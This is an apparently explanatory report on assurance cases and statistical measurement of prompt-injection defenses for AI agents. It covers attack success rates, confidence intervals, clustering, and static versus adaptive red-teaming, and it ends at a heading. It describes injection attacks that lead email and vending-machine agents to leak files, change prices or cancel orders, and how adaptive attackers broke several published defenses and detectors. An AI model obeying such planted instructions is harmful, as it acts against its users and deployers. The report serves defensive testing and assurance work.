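| Assertion-based | Safe outright, or at least as safe as something else | The assistant leaks files no more often than the previous version |
| Constrained | Safe within stated limits | The assistant is safe while it reads only internal mail |
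| Capability-limited, control-based | Something outside the model prevents the harm | The assistant cannot send mail to outside addresses |
| Capability-limited, intrinsic | The model's own behavior prevents the harm | The model does not follow instructions in emails |

Under this scheme, a refusal trained into the model is intrinsic, while a filter around the model is a control. The distinction helps assign responsibility, but it doesn't separate defenses that can fail by chance from those that follow fixed rules. A prompt injection probe, for example, is a control, yet it misses some attacks. Lee and colleagues also classify the reasoning behind intrinsic claims as deductive, although they expect behavioral tests to support it. For a learned defense, nearly all the evidence has to come from those tests.

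The arguments in safety cases fall into six groups. An author can argue that several safeguards together are sufficient, that the system is no worse than a comparator, that estimated risk is below a limit, that engineers have found and removed the cause of a failure, that the system lacks a dangerous capability, or that it complies with a recognized standard. The evidence is of seven kinds: tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgment, formal proofs, records of real use, and analysis of the model's internal workings. Clymer and colleagues argue that estimated risk is below a limit and support this with red-team tests, a risk model, and a good deal of expert judgment.

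The review also found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. They often report red-team results without saying how much the tests covered or how independent the testers were. No more than 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring after deployment.

Lee and colleagues' worked example shows how easily a safety case can miss prompt injection. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, the model and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans and an acceptance limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. The two rates differ by less than one bid in 200, but the bigger problem is that the trial did not test for prompt injection. It measured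 agreement, fairness and the quality of the justifications, although bidders have an obvious motive to plant instructions in documents that an AI model will score.

### How much of the misuse case carries over to injection?

Bans and identity checks are much less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the account holder and may have no account with the provider. The account that carried out the action belongs to the victim, so banning it would only add to the harm. A provider can block the sender, but the attacker can easily get a new email address. Bans still have some effect on attackers who practice on their own accounts with the same provider.

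The formula that converts effort into risk also fails for prompt injection. It assumes that attempts are independent and that each novice has to spend time evading the safeguards. An injection attacker can do that work once and then reuse the same email. If the assistants that read it all run on the same model, they are likely to fail together. The harm then depends on how many agents read the email and what their tools let them do, which the formula leaves out. The closest equivalent in the misuse case is a jailbreak that everyone can use. Each novice would still have weeks of work to do, so the risk would build up over months, whereas an email agent can leak a file in two tool calls.

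For the same reason, a month is far too long a response time. Even with retraining every 24 hours, the agents would read the morning's mail before the update. A fast response could still protect people who hadn't yet received the malicious email, but not the first victims. Prompt injection acts fast and can do significant harm in a few requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is hard to justify when a few requests can do that much harm, and they leave fast-acting threats as an open question.

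The baseline risk is also different for prompt injection. A novice could attempt the same harm without an AI assistant, so the developer in the misuse case subtracts that risk from the total. A company without an email assistant has no risk of one being hijacked, so there is little to subtract unless the company counts the risk from ordinary phishing emails, which already fool some employees.

Prompt injection is easier to defend against than misuse in one respect, because the victim wants the defense to work, whereas a misuser keeps trying to get the dangerous answer. The victim can refuse to approve a suspicious message, and the company can remove tools that the assistant doesn't need. The harm is also an action, which ordinary software can block.

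The steps that survive mostly need some changes:

| Step in the misuse case | What changes for injection |
|---|---|
| Claim that expected harm is below a threshold | The harm is leaked data, lost money or damaged records |
| Representative set of harmful requests | Each test needs a user's task as well as an attacker's goal, since forwarding a file is harmful only if the wrong person asked for it |
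| Skilled red team with no stake in the launch | The team has to match professional criminals, not only novices |
| Curves of time against requests fulfilled | One success may be enough, so the time to the first working attack matters most |
| Extrapolation beyond the tested hours | Nothing, and it is just as uncertain |
| Continuous testing after launch | The tests have to cover new tools and sources of content as well as new attacks |
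| Simulation of a sudden failure | The result depends on the agent's permissions and on how quickly someone can revoke them |

Evidence is also harder to gather for agents than in the misuse case, where the developer runs the model, the classifiers and the user accounts and so holds all the evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work between developers, who defend their models against prompt injection, and deployers, who can isolate the agent, limit its access and monitor what it does. A company writing a case for its email assistant therefore needs test results from its supplier, which may know nothing about the company's tools. These results are also hard to compare between suppliers. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed about injection and found that they used different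 kinds of documents, and that Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests.

### Is there a published case for prompt injection?

As of December 2026, no assurance case written specifically for prompt injection appears to have been published. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, none of which has "prompt injection" in its title, but they stopped collecting studies in August 2025 and excluded security papers that weren't framed as assurance. Companies may have written such cases privately.

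The closest example is a proposal in an undated essay by tairc, *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, which recommends that organizations publish an assurance case for their injection tests and keep the working attacks in a restricted record. The public part would describe the system's boundary, the assumed attacker, the test coverage, the exact versions tested, the scoring rules, how well the system still did its ordinary work, the kinds of failure found, the fixes and the remaining risk. tairc also wants testers to record how far each attack got. If an agent attempts a forbidden action and a fixed rule stops it, the system has worked even though the model failed, and a single attack success rate can hide this difference.

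Other recent work covers agents more generally. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need, but it deals mainly with safety and only briefly with security. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) offers a formal record of which claims about an agent the available tests address. Its strict rule against counting evidence from one deployment toward another would stop the email company from relying on OpenAI's simulated inboxes.

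Developers do publish attack success rates. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of an adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, when it was using a web browser with the newest safeguards. Anthropic added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. A deployer who wants to turn such a figure into a claim about its own agent has no published safety case to follow.

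## What does a measured attack success rate prove?

A company that wants to use a published test in its own argument usually starts with the number of attacks tried and the number that worked. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that none of 1,100 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5.1 while it was using a web browser with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The true success rate may still be above zero. If one attack in 5,000 worked, a test of this size would most likely record no successes. The result does support an upper limit on the rate, which depends on what the tester can fairly count as a separate trial.

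### When no attack succeeds

Suppose every attack has the same unknown probability *p* of success, and the attacks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the next. Then all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising it would be to see no successes. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

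(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence upper bound on the attack success rate is roughly 3/*n* for any sizable test, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 1,100 attempts, the bound is 0.27%. Halving it requires twice as many attacks, still without a single success.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular defense. If many testers calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. To say there is a 95% chance that Fable 5.1's rate is below 0.27%, a tester would also need a belief, formed before the test, about how likely different rates were.

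For the 16,600 failed attack emails in OpenAI's test of its dots agents, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.018% on the success rate per email, if the emails were independent. If each of the 100 simulated runs counts as one trial instead, the bound is about 3% per run. The formula does not fit OpenAI's other test, in which GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email. Later attempts were presumably better than earlier ones, so there was no single *p* to estimate.

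### When some attacks succeed

Once a few attacks succeed, the tester needs an interval with a lower and an upper limit. The textbook interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of attempts. It is unreliable for rare events. With no successes, it runs from zero to zero, however short the test was.

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a safer method that extends the reasoning above. Their upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a count this low or lower is 2.5%, and their lower limit is the value at which the chance of a count this high or higher is 2.5%. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be somewhat wide.

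Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and calculates the standard error from *p* itself instead of from *p̂*. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Wilson's interval covers the true rate about 95% of the time on average but less often for some values of *p*. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the more cautious choice for an assurance case, though the two seldom differ enough to change a decision. Applied to Anthropic's results for browser use and for computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, they give:

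| Result for Fable 5.1 | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, 0 of 1,100 attempts | 0% | 0 to 0.33% | 0 to 0.35% |
| Browser use, 0 of 110 scenarios | 0% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 3.4% |
| Computer use, 2 of 2,800 attempts | 0.07% | 0.009% to 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.26% |
| Computer use, 2 of 14 scenarios | 14% | 1.8% to 43% | 4.0% to 40% |

The upper limit in the first row is 0.33%, not the 0.27% that 3/*n* gives, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, which raises the limit to about 3.7/*n*. A deployer who only worries that the rate is too high can use the one-sided bound, as long as they say so in the assurance case.

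### Attempts or scenarios?

The table contains two very different answers for each test, and which one you use matters far more than whether you use Clopper–Pearson or Wilson intervals.

For the browser test, Anthropic built 110 environments that the model had never seen in training and ran ten attempts in each. It selected them so that the model always encountered the attack, and a program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked. Claude Fable 5.1 ran with "auto mode", which combines prompt injection probes with the classifier on outgoing tool calls. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the one-sided bound is 0.27%. If the ten attempts in an environment always succeeded or failed together, there were effectively only 110 trials, and the bound is 2.7%.

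The second figure is the safe one to quote, because the average success rate per attempt cannot exceed the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. An upper bound on that share is therefore also an upper bound on the average success rate.

Anthropic's own data show that attempts do cluster. In the same test without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, a rate of 2.64%. Had they been independent with equal chances, they would have been spread over about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but they fell in only ten. Survey statisticians handle this by shrinking the sample. With *m* attempts per scenario and a correlation *ρ* between attempts in the same scenario, *n* attempts are worth about

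*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. A standard model for clustered counts, the beta-binomial, gives a *ρ* of about 0.4 when fitted to those two figures. The 1,100 attempts are then worth about 240, and the bound for zero successes is about 1.2%. This assumes that attempts cluster equally with auto mode on, which nobody can check from a test with no successes.

The computer-use results show the same problem on a smaller sample of scenarios. Shade's two successes against Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios. In the same test against Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking on, five attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If successes were equally likely in every scenario, the chance of all five occurring in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000. Fable 5.1 scores better than Opus 5 per attempt but worse per scenario. Anthropic treats the per-attempt difference as noise, which seems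 right.

Which interval a company should use depends on its claim. The range from 0.009% to 0.26% applies to further attempts in the same 14 scenarios, and it assumes the attempts are independent. The range from 1.8% to 43% applies to new scenarios of the same general type, each facing 200 attempts. A company's own inbox, with its own tools and kind of mail, is a new scenario, so the second range applies. With only 14 scenarios tested, such an attacker might break into a new one rarely or nearly half the time.

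Another way to allow for clustering is the bootstrap. The tester draws scenarios at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the success rate. After this has been done thousands of times, the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026) includes a bootstrap that draws whole cases, alongside Wilson intervals, in its tests of a control layer for programming agents. The bootstrap works well with many scenarios and badly with few. For Fable 5.1's computer-use result, it gives about 0 to 0.18%, whose upper limit is lower than that of the interval that ignores clustering. This happens because the new sets can contain only the 14 scenarios that Gray Swan tested, and in those no more than one attempt in 200 succeeded. If no attempts had succeeded, every recalculated rate would be zero, and so would both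 ends of the interval.

More attempts in the same scenarios help little with any of this. To shrink the larger bound, a tester needs more scenarios, which take a lot of work because someone has to build a realistic task, an environment and a scoring method for each one.

An average success rate can also combine results from several models. In the browser test without safeguards, other Anthropic classifiers sent 16% of the attempts to older models, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 12% when an older model answered and 0.9% when Fable 5.1 did. If a deployer's ordinary work triggers those classifiers more often, the same attacks would succeed more than 2.64% of the time on average.

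### At least one success in *k* attempts

Testers can estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts without running thousands of separate series. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them contains a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two successes in 200 attempts, this gives 1% for one attempt and 9.8% for ten. Dinu and Zeba point out that it is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* if the trials are independent and share a single *p*.

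Real attempts don't share one, as Shade's coding results already suggested, and the Gray Swan benchmark of attacks from public competitions shows how much this matters. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, describe one such competition. The version that Anthropic used has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic's reported figures, next to what the formula predicts from the rate at *k* = 1, are:

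| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10, reported | *k* = 10, formula | *k* = 15, reported | *k* = 15, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

For Claude Fable 5, the reported rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, by more than rounding can explain. Attacks differ in strength and scenarios in difficulty, so most of the easy successes come in the first few attempts. For Fable 5.1, rounding alone may explain the gap. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07%, and the formula gives 0.7% and 1.0% when calculated from that rate.

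The difference looks small at 15 attempts but grows quickly with more. Claude Fable 5's three figures match, to the decimal, a benchmark in which attacks never succeed in seven out of eight scenarios and each attempt in the eighth has a 4.8% chance of success. In that benchmark, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 12.5% of scenarios. If every attempt in every scenario had a 0.6% chance, the figure would be 70%. Many other mixtures fit the same three numbers, so the rate at 15 attempts does not determine the rate at 200.

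Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, gives a more extreme example. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but the actual attacker reached 78.6% only at the 200th attempt. A tester would get that percentage if attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios and never in the other three. The attacker would then have learned very little from its later attempts in those three.

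Small counts also limit what a benchmark can show about parts of a system. Anthropic concludes from the Gray Swan results that passing requests to an older model does not make Fable 5.1 less robust on this benchmark, because attacks succeeded at similar rates, in one of 1,653 runs when the older model answered and four of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for one success in 1,653 runs is about 0.002% to 0.34%, so the older model could be several times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1 and still produce this result.

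OpenAI has published two results for GPT-6 Astra that seem hard to reconcile because they use different units. On its internal test of indirect attacks, 0.21% of queries succeeded, which OpenAI presents as 99.79% resisted. Based on 1,810 attacks from the Gray Swan competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 0.21% per query would give only a 3.1% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts.

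The number of attempts therefore explains only part of the difference. For a given average rate per attempt, variation between scenarios can only lower the 15-attempt figure, so 8.5% requires an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, nearly three times the internal rate. The Gray Swan attacks were evidently more effective against Astra than those from GPT-Red, which also helped to train Astra. A reader who saw only "99.79%" would probably underestimate the risk.

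### One message sent to many agents

The number of attempts also grows when an attacker sends the same message to many people. Suppose a message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking any one agent, and an attacker sends it to 1,000 agents. The chance that it works at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, 1,000 malicious emails will hijack an agent once on average. A company that processes 20 such emails a week would reach that number in about a year, so it could expect about one hijacking a year even though the risk from any single email is small.

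This sum assumes independence too, although agents that run on the same model are likely to fail together. At the opposite extreme, each message works on either all of the agents or none, and 0.1% of messages work on all of them. The attacker then has a 0.1% chance of hijacking all 1,000 agents and a 99.9% chance of hijacking none. The expected number of victims is still one. The two cases are equally bad for the company with one assistant, but an insurer or a model provider should care a lot about which is closer to the truth.

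Both versions still treat the attacker's message as a random draw. Suppose instead that one message in 100 works 10% of the time and the rest never work. The average is again 0.1%. An attacker who tests messages on their own account until they find one that works, then sends only that one, can expect 100 victims.

An upper bound on the attack success rate is reassuring only if it is far below one divided by the number of expected exposures. Anthropic's browser result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.27% per attempt, on the favorable assumption that attempts are independent. At that rate, 1,000 exposures would have a 93% chance of producing at least one success. To show at 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%, a tester would need about 298,000 independent attempts without a success. In general, the number of attempts needed at that confidence is about three times the number of planned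 exposures, divided by the risk that the deployer will accept.

### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years. Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict reliability from how failures become less frequent as engineers fix bugs, but concluded that these don't remove the need for excessive testing.

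In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One of their arguments is easy to carry over. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion about *p*, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* attempts without a success, the assessor's probability that the next *m* attempts will also fail is

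(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so after a long run of failed attacks, the odds are roughly even that every attack in another run of the same length would fail. For the 1,100 browser attempts, the formula gives a 52% chance that the next 1,000 would all fail, again assuming the favorable case of independent attempts.

An email assistant doesn't need the reliability of a flight-control system, and automated attackers work quickly. Establishing a bound of 0.01% per attempt takes about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible for a developer that has already run 16,600 in one test. The main obstacles now are probably the number of distinct scenarios and how often the supplier updates the model.

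### Adding other evidence with conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have reasons other than test results to trust a defense. Bayesian statistics can combine those reasons with the results, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible value of *p* before the test, and hardly anyone can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, then uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

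*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and gives no other information. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief is that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as about 1%, with almost all of it coming from the doubt.

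Testing helps because it quickly rules out the very bad cases. The stubborn case is a failure rate just above the limit, which a clean test is least likely to expose. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence that *p* is no higher than a small value *ε*, and let *b* be the limit that the company needs to establish. After *n* attempts without a success, the lowest possible confidence that *p* is within *b* is

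*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

For a limit *b* of 0.1% and a target of 95% confidence, the ordinary bound requires about 3,000 clean attempts. Under this method, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% needs only 830. If the initial confidence was 50%, the assessor needs 3,270, and if it was 10%, 5,710. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from a published case.) An assessor with good reasons to trust the system before the test therefore needs fewer clean attempts than the ordinary bound requires, and one with weak reasons needs more.

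An engineer can be 90% confident in a short piece of code after reading it. For a learned defense, such as a hardened model or a probe, most of the reasons for confidence are earlier tests, often with similar attacks. Including those tests in both *θ* and *n* would count the same evidence twice. Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes the assumption visible, because the company has to write down *θ* and defend it.

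### Forecasting rare behavior

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a different approach, for trying to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A single query can have a small but measurable probability of producing a bad output, and the method estimates that probability for each query in a moderately sized sample. The highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the trend can be extended to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

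They forecast several kinds of undesirable behavior, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method uses more information than a count of successes and failures, because it treats a failed attack that had a 2% chance of success as a warning, while a count would record it the same way as a hopeless one.

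For prompt injection, the same idea could help estimate how strong the best of a million attack emails would be, if they came from the same source as the thousand in the test. That assumption is more reasonable for ordinary users, whose queries next month will resemble this month's, than for attackers, who can study the system instead of sampling more emails at random.

### How often do published results include intervals?

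The available evidence suggests that papers rarely measure the uncertainty in their attack success rates. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyze the attack success rates they reported. That 10% includes papers that used measures such as precision and recall, which describe how well a classifier works and give no margin of error. Even fewer used methods that account for variation in the rate. The 40 papers concern safety evaluation in general, so the share for prompt injection alone may differ.

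Developers are inconsistent about reporting statistical uncertainty. OpenAI prints 95% intervals with its results for a fixed set of jailbreaks. Anthropic prints margins of error for its tests on election-related requests but not in its tables of prompt injection results, where it marks the best score in each column without taking the margin of error into account. In the browser test, for example, one of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with auto mode on and none succeeded against Fable 5.1, but a difference of one success is no evidence that the newer model is better.

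A reader can calculate the missing intervals if the developer gives the counts, as Anthropic does for many of its tests. A percentage without the number of attempts, scenarios and successes is much less useful. Ideally the developer would also publish the number of successes in each scenario, because outsiders can't measure the clustering without it.

### Attacks like those in the test

Every formula in this section also assumes that real attacks are drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. More data can't relax this assumption, and the bound doesn't cover attackers who search for kinds of attack the tester didn't sample.

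In Anthropic's browser test, the testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. The 2.7% bound therefore applies to attacks developed against an older model. Someone who developed attacks against Fable 5.1 itself, with auto mode on, might succeed more often, and we can't infer how much more often from zero successes in 110 scenarios. Results on the Gray Swan benchmark suggest that such tailoring matters. Models that people had targeted in the competitions usually did worse on the resulting benchmark than models that hadn't taken part, so Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparison.

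Machado and colleagues put 520 harmful requests to seven small open models and found that small changes to the prompt, such as adding or removing an instruction to be harmless or a required opening for the answer, changed the attack success rate by more than chance could explain. These were jailbreaks on models with at most eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than current ones, but they show that a measured rate depends on how the request is made.

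Developers can test part of the assumption by holding some attacks back. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. If a model does equally well on both halves, it has learned more than one attacker's patterns. But OpenAI also chose the held-out attacker, so the result extends the claim only to that attacker.

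The best-documented failure of the assumption involves Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's developers reported success rates below 10% for static attacks, but that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. The original measurement may have been accurate for the attacks it used. Testing more attacks of the same kind would have produced a narrower interval around the same low rate.

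## What does testing with adaptive attackers add?

Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rates came from a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of attacks. The high ones came from adaptive attackers, people or programs that revise their attacks after seeing how the defense responds. Anyone who seriously wants a company's files will do the same, so adaptive tests are closer to the real threat. They are also harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the attacker is.

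### Why static benchmarks overstate security

People write fixed attacks before seeing the defense, but its developers may already have seen the attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many developers use example attacks to design or train a defense, then rely on it to stop other attacks. They add that a defense that stops almost everything in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to break with new attacks.

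Fixed attacks also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol on known injection attacks in data from connected apps. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 Instant 1.000, so the test can no longer show whether a new model is better. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the automated attacker GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

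A benchmark can also omit whole kinds of attack. Most benchmarks test planted instructions that send the agent off on a different task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the agent's existing task, for example by getting an agent that settles disputes to refund too much. Against a defense that finds and removes suspicious text, the most direct of these attacks succeeded in 2.4% of attempts, averaged over five older models, while two less direct types succeeded in 9.5% and 12.1%. A benchmark containing only the direct type would give a success rate of 2.4%, even though an attacker could switch to the other types when direct attempts failed.

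Static benchmarks are useful because they are easy to rerun when a supplier updates its model, and they test every model against the same attacks. Many real attackers will also reuse published attacks. A good result supports a claim about known attacks, but a company would be wrong to read it as a claim about all attacks.

### Twelve defenses under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published a study of 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a program that uses the model's internal calculations, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), a search program that keeps and modifies its best attempts, and more than 500 people in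 an online competition. They tested each defense with the automated attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and also tested some in the competition.

The automated attackers had these results. The rates are in effect per scenario, because each attacker keeps refining its attempts at a given target:

| Approach | Defense | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
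| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

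Fixed attacks, by contrast, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Spotlighting is the technique Microsoft uses to mark outside text.

Researchers in image recognition had already seen many published defenses broken by variants of known attacks, and had found that training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect a model against new ones. Training worked better when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, though it protected only against the kinds of attack they used. Nasr and colleagues complain that tests of language models had become even weaker than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier. Anthropic now cites their paper to explain why it doesn't rely on static benchmarks.

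The study refutes the claim that these defenses stop nearly all attacks, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources, and the search program could see the detectors' confidence scores, which outsiders usually can't see. They warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers because the tests differed. They also think detectors are useful for blocking some unsophisticated attackers.

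### What an adaptive test has to specify

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defense works and plans around it. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker queries the target repeatedly and improves the attack after each response. An attacker can be either without being the other, so a test report should describe both what the attacker knew and what feedback it received. In the MELON result, knowledge of the defense raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

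An attacker's access determines what feedback they get. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, those who see its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only the outputs. A stranger who emails the company's assistant may see even less, perhaps only whether the files arrive, but could practice on a similar assistant first. OpenAI tested this route on an AI-run vending machine in its office, giving GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on before having it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order.

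The attacker's budget includes the number of attempts and the computing power or working hours behind them. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario, and the strongest attackers that He and colleagues used get about 250. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for a general claim of security. A company worried about small-time criminals could reasonably use a lower one if it states that limit in its claim.

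Testers also need to say what the attacker was trained on. Gray Swan lets Shade practice on the test scenarios with older Claude models as its targets. It then stops the training and uses the finished attacker to test the newest models. Shade benefits from knowing the scenarios, but it is probably less effective than if it had been trained against the newest models.

The stopping rule can change the success rate per attempt even if the attacker finds the same weakness. If an attacker first succeeds on the tenth attempt in a scenario and stops there, the rate is 10%. If it instead repeats the successful attack until its 200 attempts run out, and the attack works every time, the rate is 95.5%. The scenario counts as broken in both cases. *AutoPI* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting only the share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts by an automated attacker that stops at its first success.

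### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

Anthropic's results for the two versions of Shade are the clearest recent demonstration of how much the attacker matters. Both versions attacked the same models in the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results without prompt injection probes and with "thinking", meaning that the model reasons in writing before it acts:

| Model | Earlier Shade, per attempt | Earlier Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, per attempt | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
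|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

An attack success rate therefore describes a pair, a defense and an attacker. Nobody could have corrected the earlier figures with a safety margin, because the per-attempt rate rose about 6-fold for Fable 5.1, 34-fold for Opus 5 and 65-fold for Sonnet 5. (Fable 5.1's figures partly describe an older model that answered many of the requests.)

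The stronger attacker also changed which models and settings looked better. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 against the earlier Shade attacker but slightly worse against the stronger one. Turning thinking off lowered the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 0.3% to 0.15% under the earlier attacker, but raised it from 19.47% to 40.30% under the stronger one. For Opus 5, turning thinking off raised the rate under the earlier attacker and lowered it under the stronger one. A company that used the earlier results to decide whether to turn thinking off would have made the wrong choice for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, judged by the later results.

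Anthropic replies that the threat model is deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries unnoticed. It calls the threat model for the stronger version of Shade "highly" permissive, but still regards that version as a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

This reply is fair for a private email assistant whose tools and instructions outsiders have never seen. It is weaker for a programming agent that thousands of companies use in its standard form, because an attacker can install a copy and practice without alerting anyone. Neither table row applies directly to the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

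### Training the attacker and the defender together

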